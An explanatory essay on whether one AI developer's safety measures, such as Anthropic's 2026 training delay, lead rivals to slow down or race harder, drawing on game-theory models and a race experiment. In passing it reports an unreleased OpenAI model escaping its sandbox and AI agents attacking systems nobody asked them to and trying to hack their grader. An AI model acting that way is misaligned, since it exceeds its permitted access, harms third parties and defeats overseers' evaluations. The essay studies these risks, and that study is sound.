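# How AI safety measures by one actor can intensify competition among others

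## How one actor's safety measure changes what others do

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its rivals then had to choose whether to slow down as well, carry on as planned, or use the delay to catch up.

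One actor's safety measure changes risk in two ways. Its direct effect is the change in risk that would occur if every other actor behaved as before. Its reciprocal effect is the change it causes in other actors' behaviour, which in turn raises or lowers risk. Their response sometimes cancels part of the gain in safety, and in the worst case it leaves the world in more danger than if nobody had taken the measure.

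### The actors and the race

The main actors are developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models. Governments write rules for developers, fund some of them, and watch what other governments do. In September 2026, for example, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord does not limit the speed of development.

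Customers, investors and job applicants also respond to a developer's safety measures. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up, had unsettled some of the two companies' customers. A customer who leaves a cautious developer for a faster one helps fund the faster one's research. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced its delay, so it now has shareholders who may judge the cost of caution differently from its managers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

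Most formal models of the AI race start from a trade-off between speed and safety. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), for example, firms divide scarce resources between the two as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of disaster but slows the firm down.

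The prize is the extra gain a firm hopes to win by arriving first, beyond what every survivor keeps. This might be market leadership for a company, or a military or economic advantage for a state. The shared hazard is the risk of a catastrophe that would harm all competitors, whoever caused it. An early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), also includes a shared hazard, since a disaster reduces every firm's payoff to zero.

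Modellers disagree about how large the prize is compared with what the losers keep, and this affects how much the danger of catastrophe deters racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the strong assumption that the winner takes everything and the runner-up loses even its sovereignty. Its players race however large the catastrophe might be, because a player who would lose nearly everything by coming second has little left for a catastrophe to take. Gan's model lets the losers keep something, so the danger does affect each lab's choice.

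### Best response and equilibrium

An actor's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others choose. In an equilibrium, every actor is already making a best response. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes this as stable because no actor can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Gan's figures illustrate this with three evenly matched labs. Each lab that survives keeps a business worth 1 unit, and the winner gets a prize of 3 more. With a one-in-three chance of winning, each lab has an expected stake of 2 units, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three stakes.

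Suppose one lab speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. Its chance of the prize rises from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which adds 2.5 percent to its stake, and having the money a month earlier adds another 0.25 percent. At the labs' current pace, this speed-up also raises the risk of catastrophe enough to reduce every lab's expected stake by about 2.75 percent. The gain and loss are equal for the lab that speeds up, so it has no reason to go faster or, by the same calculation, slower.

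If all three labs slow down by a month together, their odds of winning don't change. Each lab gives up 0.25 percent because the money comes later, but gains about 8.25 percent because all three sources of danger have shrunk. Every lab would therefore agree to the joint delay, although none would delay for a month alone.

These numbers are meant to illustrate a mechanism, not to serve as estimates. Gan tuned the model so that racing labs would settle on spending half their computing power on research, which is why gain and loss balance at that point. The lopsided incentive does not depend on this tuning, because a lab acting alone gets all of the improvement in its own odds but bears only part of the danger it creates.

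An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a market has more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms do this because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they raced, so they may as well race and hope to win.

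When one actor adopts a safety measure, the others' existing choices may no longer be their best responses. Whether they will then slow down or speed up is an open question. Restraint is a strategic complement if it makes rivals want to slow down and a strategic substitute if it makes them want to speed up, and theorists have built plausible models of both. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, accept that a firm may choose not to slow down because a rival would press ahead, but show that rivalry can also produce mutual restraint. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to moving first can push firms to deploy too early, but also that firms may delay so they can learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves.

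### Splitting the total effect

Let R be the risk of catastrophe. It depends on one actor's action, a (say, how many weeks it delays a model), and on a rival's action, b (say, how fast the rival trains its own). The total effect of a small increase in a is

dR/da = ∂R/∂a + (∂R/∂b × db/da)

The term ∂R/∂a is the measure's direct effect on risk, with the rival's behaviour held constant. Inside the brackets, db/da is the rival's response to the measure, and ∂R/∂b is the change in risk per unit of that response. If there are several rivals, each has its own bracketed term.

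Take a measure that would cut the risk from 40 percent to 30 if nobody reacted. The outcome then depends on the response:

| Response of others | Change in risk from the response | Net change | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | −10 points | 30% |
| Offset | +4 points | −6 points | 34% |
| Backfire | +13 points | +3 points | 43% |
| Reinforcement | −3 points | −13 points | 27% |

An offset is a response that cancels part of a measure's direct benefit. A backfire is a response strong enough to leave total risk higher than it would have been without the measure. A measure with an offset is still worth having if its other drawbacks are tolerable. Critics who argue that a measure is harmful must therefore show not only that rivals will respond to it, but that their response will add more risk than the measure directly removes.

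The bracketed term is a product, so a strong response alone does not make it large. A company far behind the leaders might double its efforts and add almost no risk, because its models are not the dangerous ones. A slight acceleration by a leading developer could add more.

Gan's paper describes an offset of this kind, though for the industry as a whole rather than for one lab. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their speed. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Their response therefore offsets 3 points of the 12-point reduction.

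The formula with derivatives holds for small changes. For a large measure, one has to compare whole situations, first changing the measure while holding everyone else's behavior fixed, and then letting the others respond. Another of Gan's calculations shows how much the order can matter. Two forces drive the labs in the model: the contest for the prize, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the hazard it adds. With both at work, the risk is 75 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common limit that binds every lab. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap, but if the other force is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent and the contest explains only 39 percent of the gap. Anyone who estimates the harm done by rivals' responses therefore has to state what they held fixed.

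### Three things that look like a reciprocal effect

An actor gives something up when it takes a safety measure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that a shift of focus to safety would come at a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the phrase "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up when it invests in safety testing. The prospect of such losses may well discourage developers from being careful, but a careful company's lower earnings do not in themselves make the world more dangerous. The loss leads to a reciprocal effect only when it changes what another actor does, for instance when a rival spends the revenue it has gained on faster research. Safety measures can also benefit the actor that takes them. Williams, Dreksler and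 colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff.

It is hard to distinguish racing caused by a safety measure from racing that would have happened anyway. A rival that trains a larger model a month after another company's delay may have ordered the chips a year earlier. Safety measures that follow a delay may also have other causes. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment in which a developer tests a model). The pause came three months before Anthropic's delay, so it cannot have been a response to that delay. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits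 on how capable AI should become relative to people. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that their proposal appeared later on the same day as Amodei's essay. The two companies may have influenced each other, or both may have reacted to the same alarming events that year.

Finally, a measure can fail even when no rival is involved. In Gan's model, an extra month of delay helps because safety researchers learn something that makes every later model less dangerous. If they learn nothing, the delay raises the risk, because the developer uses each dangerous system for longer without getting better at controlling it. This harm is a direct effect of the delay, so competitors are not to blame for it and an agreement among them would not fix it.

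### Counterfactuals and interested parties

Every claim about a reciprocal effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the measure, which nobody can observe. Comparing before and after is not an adequate substitute, because the industry's speed changes from month to month. The choice of baseline can decide the answer. Williams and colleagues describe several baselines people use to judge the risk a new model adds: what humans can do unaided, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. For example, the same model can look dangerous compared with the world of 2023 but harmless compared with a rival's latest release.

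Amodei makes an unusually large counterfactual claim. In his account, Anthropic's founding idea was that a careful company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it, mostly by getting others to copy its practices. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". In the terms above, he identifies both a reinforcement and an offset, and judges the reinforcement to be larger. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts both mechanisms but doubts that the benefit justifies a faster race, because he thinks Anthropic's safety standard is still far too low. Amodei's evidence consists mainly of his experience with recruits and his own reading of the company's record. It supports the existence of the good effect but does not show how large that effect is relative to the bad one. Better evidence would include rivals'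 plans from before the measure, or the conduct of similar developers whom the measure did not affect.

Most people who claim that rivals would exploit one developer's restraint have a stake in the claim. A developer that does not want to slow down has reason to overstate how eagerly its rivals would exploit a pause. So does a developer that wants a law to bind everyone, because making unilateral restraint look bad strengthens the case for a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita observes in the University of Chicago's account that firms may favour industry-wide rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that the company calling for a slowdown was then winning the race and preparing to go public.

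Other actors have an interest in denying that their safety measures intensify competition. A company that enters the race in the name of safety doesn't want to hear that its presence speeds up the others, and a government that restricts a rival's access to technology is reluctant to admit that it may have spurred the rival on. These motives don't settle whether a given claim is true, since people with a motive to exaggerate are sometimes right.

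*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs that each have private evidence about how dangerous AI has become. Each lab must decide whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, a lab that suspects its rival of inflating the danger will not act on the rival's warning. Both labs also set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning can fail to make them act together.

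## When rivals match restraint and when they exploit it

When a rival slows down, a lab's best response is to slow down too if the rival's restraint reduces what the lab would gain by going slightly faster. If the restraint increases that gain, the lab's best response is to speed up.

Economists first drew this distinction for markets with a few large sellers. When one airline raises its fares on a route, its competitor can raise its own without losing as many passengers as before, so fare increases are usually strategic complements. When one oil producer pumps less, the price of oil rises and every other producer earns more from an extra barrel, so output cuts are usually strategic substitutes. In both cases, firms respond to what is profitable, regardless of goodwill. Similarly, a lab that exploits a rival's pause may fear a catastrophe as much as the lab that paused.

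Whether restraint spreads also depends on how rivals respond to it. If the labs' speeds are strategic complements, lab A's slower pace leads lab B to slow down, which gives A a reason to slow down further. If they are strategic substitutes, B speeds up, which makes speed less rewarding for A, so A slows down further and the gap between them widens.

### How Gan's labs choose their speed

The three evenly matched labs in the earlier example come from a model in which Gan works out both directions. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab picks a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

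Doubling the lab's research share from 25 to 50 percent shortens the period only from about 22 months to 18. The difference is small because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slower lab does its later research with many more chips.

Each lab's hazard comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. With Gan's baseline numbers, a slow lab's safety researchers learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the hazard of spending longer at each level of capability. When all N labs go at the same speed, each contributes 1/N of the total hazard.

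A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning. Arriving first helps a lot but does not guarantee the prize, perhaps because customers can switch to a later model.

Each lab then maximizes the product of three things:

payoff = S × D × (B + Πp)

S is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe. D is a discount for waiting, at 0.25% per month. B is the value that every surviving lab keeps, Π is the prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it.

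### When rivals slow down

Suppose one lab slows down a little and its rivals reconsider their own speed. The danger falls, so S rises for everyone. This gives the rivals no reason to change speed, because it raises their payoff by the same percentage whether they go fast or slow. D depends only on a lab's own arrival date, so the other lab's slowdown doesn't change it. The rivals' response therefore depends entirely on the last factor, the contest for the prize. Their chance of winning, p, has risen, and how they respond depends on whether a month of extra speed is now worth more or less to them.

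Measured as a proportion of what the lab already expects to have, the contest makes each month of speed worth

κ × Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp)

where κ (kappa) stands for how strongly a month's lead affects the odds. Gan sets it at 0.075.

A higher p has two opposing effects on this expression. The product p(1 − p) reflects how many points an extra month adds to a lab's chance of winning, and it is largest when that chance is even. A lab that starts with one chance in three moves closer to even when a competitor falls back, so an extra month adds more than before, which gives the lab a reason to speed up. But the denominator also grows. The lab now expects to end up with more, all of which it would lose in a catastrophe, so it has a reason for caution because each extra point of winning chance is smaller relative to what it puts at risk.

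The second pull is stronger when Πp² is greater than B(1 − 2p). If the labs start out level, p is 1/N, and the condition becomes

Π / B > N(N − 2)

A small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize divided by the value each survivor keeps is above N(N − 2), and speed up if it is below.

With two labs the threshold is 0, so any prize makes the rival slow down. Each lab starts with an even chance of winning, which is where a month of speed raises that chance the most, so only the pull toward caution remains. With three labs the prize must exceed 3 times what each survivor keeps, and with four it must exceed 8 times. Labs in a larger field start further below an even chance, so a competitor slowing down does more to increase what they gain from speed.

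The table applies Gan's expression to three labs and several prize sizes. It shows how much each of the other two labs gains from one month of extra speed when one lab holds back.

| Prize as a multiple of B | All three level (p = 33%) | One falls behind (p = 40%) | One is out of contention (p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.29% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 2.50% | 2.45% | 2.25% |
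| 10 | 3.85% | 3.60% | 3.13% |

With a prize of half B, the rivals want to go faster no matter how far the third lab falls behind. With a prize equal to B, they speed up in response to moderate restraint but return to their old pace if the third lab drops out entirely. With the largest prize, they slow down from the start. The row for a prize of 3 is Gan's baseline, which is exactly at the threshold. There, the rivals don't respond to very small restraint but slow down in response to large restraint.

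A bigger prize makes rivals more willing to follow a careful lab. It also makes every lab race harder to begin with, which lends some support to the usual argument that an enormous prize makes restraint hopeless. With a prize equal to B, the labs put about 8 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk of catastrophe is 49 percent. When Gan raises the prize to 9 times B and changes nothing else, they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81 percent. So rivals are most inclined to follow where the race is most dangerous. But labs at the 95 percent ceiling may not cut back at all if their incentive to race weakens only slightly.

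Even when rivals speed up, restraint reduces the total danger unless their combined acceleration outweighs it. With three labs that start level, restraint would backfire only if each rival added more than half a percentage point of research for every point the careful lab gave up. In all the cases of unilateral restraint that Gan calculates, the rivals slow down instead.

### What one lab achieves alone

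Gan starts from the racing baseline of 50 percent research and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. One lab then commits to a lower research share, and the other two choose their best responses. Gan compares the resulting risk with the risk under a common rule that holds all three labs to the same lower share.

| Research share of the careful lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk under a common rule |
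|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A share of 0.06 percent would maximize the labs' total payoff if a common rule bound all of them. A lab that adopts this share alone takes 69 months to get through the takeoff period instead of 18. By almost halting its research, the lab lowers the risk from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

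Most of that 18-point fall is a direct effect. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be about 61 percent under Gan's hazard formula, because one of the three sources of danger has nearly disappeared. The rivals' slowdown accounts for the remaining 4 points. In this example, then, the rivals weakly reinforce the lab's restraint rather than offsetting or reversing its effect. One lab achieves little because the other two still create most of the risk, and their cut from 50 to 35 percent delays them by only about two months.

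The careful lab also ends up worse off. It arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to roughly one in eighty. Under Gan's payoff formula, its payoff falls by about a fifth, even counting its better chance of survival. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, because the rivals gain both the added safety and most of the careful lab's chance at the prize. A lab's managers could therefore accept the model's figures and still decline to go first.

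Even a moderate common rule, which leaves the odds of winning unchanged, can reduce risk more than unilateral restraint. When Gan caps the common delay at 12 months, the best rule lowers the risk to 47 percent. Three labs that each wait a year therefore reduce the risk more than one lab does by waiting more than four years.

A voluntary pledge to adopt the common share would not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But Gan's labs choose their speed only once, so they cannot respond to a broken pledge, unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which can react to one another over time.

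These percentages, too, follow from scenario inputs rather than estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, racing labs would not settle on 50 percent research at any strength of contest. Gan also runs a milder scenario in which racing carries a 25 percent risk and the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the rule's advantage shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

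A more serious limitation is that the model's payoffs leave out the revenue labs earn along the way. In the model, a lab that cuts research shifts the freed computing power to serving customers but gains nothing from it. A real lab would earn money from those customers, at least until its models fell too far behind, so Gan may overstate how much a lab loses through restraint. But a real lab that fell four years behind would probably struggle to keep the business that the model assumes it keeps.

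### If only the most reckless developer matters

In Gan's model every lab adds some danger of its own, so one lab's caution always reduces the total. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that the danger depends only on the least careful player. His opening example is the fear among Manhattan Project scientists that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that can happen above some unknown explosive yield, the danger depends on the largest bomb anyone sets off, so building a smaller one doesn't reduce it if someone else sets off a larger one.

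In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's odds of winning, but if any player crosses the unknown threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe. A player that is more careful than its loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without becoming any safer, so it does better to loosen its restrictions to match that rival's. In every equilibrium in which players don't randomize, all of them choose the same level of restriction, even if some care much less about winning than others.

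The player that values victory most determines how loose that common level is, because it is the most tempted to go further. A level that the others accept will not last if that player does not accept it. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being careful alone. Safer equilibria may exist too, and Polborn cites an older argument that players would settle on the safest one.

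The risk of catastrophe depends on how decisive a technical advantage is. In Polborn's numerical example, even the most reckless player values the prize at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. When a technology that is 10 percent stronger gives its owner odds of about 4 to 3 against a rival, the risk of catastrophe with two players is about 7 percent. If the same advantage gives odds of about 17 to 1, the risk is still about 42 percent, despite how much the players would lose.

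Restraint can backfire here. With three players and the more decisive contest, the same formula gives a risk of about 39 percent. If one player quits the contest, the risk rises to 42 percent, because the other two have a better chance of winning and so a stronger reason to loosen their restrictions. The increase is small, but nothing offsets it, since the danger never depended on the player that quit.

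This result arises for the same reason as Gan's threshold, because Polborn's payoff can be written in the same form as Gan's, with the value of surviving in place of B. With three players, a small step of restraint by one then leads the others to tighten their own restrictions only if the prize is worth more than three times as much as survival. Polborn finds it hard to imagine even a prize worth as much as survival, because a player who valued it that highly would accept a 50-50 gamble between winning and extinction.

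How rivals respond to restraint therefore depends heavily on what decision-makers think they would lose. A company that counts only its business may well see a prize several times larger than what a runner-up keeps, and by Gan's condition it would tend to follow a rival's restraint. Someone who counts their own life and everyone else's will see the prize as small by comparison. Such a person would race less hard to begin with, but in a field of three or more would be more likely to speed up a little when a rival slows down. This uncomfortable implication comes from models in which each player considers only its own payoff, and a person who also cared about the danger to others might respond quite differently.

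### If rivals can see each other stop

Polborn's players all choose at the same time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also assume that the danger depends only on the most advanced developer, but their two firms advance step by step and watch each other. Each firm can stop at any time but cannot start again. A firm that stops keeps earning money from the technology it already has, though less if its rival has moved ahead.

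In one model, a more advanced rival is assumed never to reduce the proportional gain a firm gets from advancing further, and may increase it. Under this assumption, one firm's restraint either strengthens its rival's incentive to hold back or leaves it unchanged. Even so, rivals do not always match restraint. While the risk is low compared with the profits from further progress, each firm keeps advancing whatever the other does. If one stops early, the other continues at least as far as a monopolist would have gone.

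Once the risk has grown enough, each firm prefers to stop as long as the other stops too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if both firms can see each other's decisions immediately, the technology never advances beyond a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, now alone in the race, will want to stop too. The first stop has no direct effect on the danger, because a rival that carried on alone would create just as much risk, so the entire benefit comes from the rival's response.

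Both games assume that danger depends on the most advanced or least careful developer, but restraint by one player is useless in Polborn's simultaneous game and can end the race in this one. Polborn notes that if his players moved one after another, only the safest equilibrium would survive. A developer that wants others to match its restraint has to act visibly and before they commit themselves.

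### When a commitment pays for itself

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, find that firms can gain from binding themselves to be careful. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously. The race then becomes safer, and every participant can end up better off, including the company that went first.

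In equilibrium, each firm is already moving at the pace that best responds to its rivals, so going slightly faster or slower would leave it almost no worse off. If promising such a change makes rivals slow down, the firm benefits from less danger and better odds against them. But once the rivals have slowed down, the firm's best response is generally not the pace it promised. Rivals who foresee this will not slow down unless they believe the firm cannot go back on its word, so the firm needs to commit itself even though the change benefits it.

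The reasoning reverses when restraint is a substitute. A small commitment to caution then does the firm almost no direct harm, but its rivals speed up and leave it worse off. The firm would instead gain by committing to go faster, to discourage them. Whether restraint is a complement or a substitute therefore determines which kind of commitment a self-interested firm wants to make, as well as affecting how much the world benefits.

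The careful lab in Gan's more pessimistic example loses a fifth of its payoff because it gives up nearly all of its research and because the baseline prize is exactly the size at which rivals don't respond to small cuts. With a somewhat larger prize, the lab would gain from a modest binding commitment but still lose from an extreme one.

The two models also differ in what a slower developer does with the resources it frees up. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a slower firm can spend more on making its own systems safe. In Gan's model, the lab gives the freed computing power to customers, and its safety improves only because it has more time to learn. A commitment therefore does more direct good in the first model, before anyone responds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitments can improve welfare "in some environments".

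### Which assumptions fit AI

Whether danger adds up across developers or depends only on the leader is partly a technical question. If the main risk is that some lab makes a mistake with a model that competent people could have controlled, each careless lab adds to the danger, and Gan's version is closer to the truth. One developer's caution then helps even if nobody copies it. If the main risk is that AI beyond a certain level escapes anyone's control, the danger depends only on the most advanced system. A careful developer in second place would reduce it only by influencing the leader, and a careful leader would reduce it only until another developer overtook them. AI development probably carries both kinds of risk.

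Another open question is what labs can learn from a rival's experience. In the main models discussed here, a developer learns nothing about the danger by watching a rival take the risk. Choi and colleagues allow for such learning, but in their model neither firm learns anything if each waits for the other to experiment first. They also find that a race to release too early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike. This is worrying for AI because competing labs build similar models by similar methods.

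The ratio of the prize to what survivors keep is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the people in charge believe. Two executives can look at the same market and disagree about whether the runner-up will have a profitable business or none. Gan's threshold also assumes that labs are evenly matched and see the same prize. If they differ in either respect, one rival may slow down in response to a pause while another speeds up.

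## Evidence on slowing down alone: a race experiment and two delays by Anthropic

Theoretical models can show how rivals might respond to a careful developer, but finding out how people actually respond requires observation. One experiment comes close to testing this, and Anthropic has twice held back an AI model on its own initiative.

### An experiment with racing pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people to play companies racing to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Each player could see the other's last choice,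 progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

Unsafe development also earned more points in every round, whatever the other player did:

| Player's choice | Points if the rival plays safe | Points if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds ran a 30 percent risk.

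These rules make safety hard to sustain even when the maximum risk is high, because the smallest lead wins the whole prize. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always plays safe. If the rival also always plays safe, it earns 59 points, including half the prize. If the rival plays unsafe once in the 90 percent group, it wins the full prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points.

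Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The findings in their title and conclusions come from patterns they looked for afterwards, so these findings are more likely to be flukes.

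The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy each other. In the main analyses, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. But in the researchers' preregistered model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

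The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of playing unsafe next. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates link a lead to slightly more risk-taking.

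The relevant case for a developer thinking of slowing down is a rival that has been taking risks and now sees its competitor play safe. In the study's fullest set of estimates, the rival's odds of playing unsafe again are about 63 percent lower than if the competitor had also played unsafe. The half-step lead the rival gains in that round raises those odds by only about 9 percent. On average, players in this game seem to have matched restraint more than they exploited it. But the player who slows down is now behind and may be tempted to take risks later to catch up.

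These figures are not a forecast for AI companies. The researchers did not assign anyone a rival who slowed down, and they warn that the figures show associations rather than causes. The game also had only two players. In Gan's model, when one of two evenly matched rivals shows restraint, the other follows whatever the size of the prize. With three or more labs, whether the others follow depends on the prize.

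A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so one player's caution did not make the other safer. AI developers, by contrast, worry about a catastrophe that would hurt them all. The players could also see every choice their rival made, while a company may not learn for months that a competitor has held something back.

### The Claude model that Anthropic held back in 2022

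Few people knew about Anthropic's first delay when it happened. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and wanted to be careful about demonstrating what the most advanced models could do.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it drew enormous public interest. Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots within months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between its model and what the public could already use had narrowed. By then OpenAI had the best-known product in the industry.

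Anthropic's restraint could not prevent a race when a competitor had similar technology and was willing to release it. But the episode is not evidence that the restraint made the race worse. OpenAI already had the models it needed for ChatGPT, and if Anthropic had launched a chatbot in the summer of 2022, the rush might have started earlier. In that case, Anthropic's delay postponed the race by a few months.

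Anthropic's decision to hold back its model is also not a good test of whether rivals match restraint, since they could hardly match a decision they did not know about. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. If so, OpenAI was reacting to the existence of Anthropic's model without knowing that Anthropic meant to hold it back. Fudenberg and Koh's result that one firm can end a race by stopping depends on the other firm seeing it stop.

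Anthropic also explained its motives after ChatGPT's success, when the company had an interest in presenting its late start as principled. The explanation may well be true, but a young company can have ordinary reasons for not launching a product.

### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Before the second delay, which was public, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading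 them.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks safety researchers now have something worth studying. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

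Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not directly slow anything down. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support, partly for legal reasons. Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

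### What Anthropic did in November

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

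At the same time, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026) and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step toward preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance.

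Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the technology could be built safely.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is far shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold.

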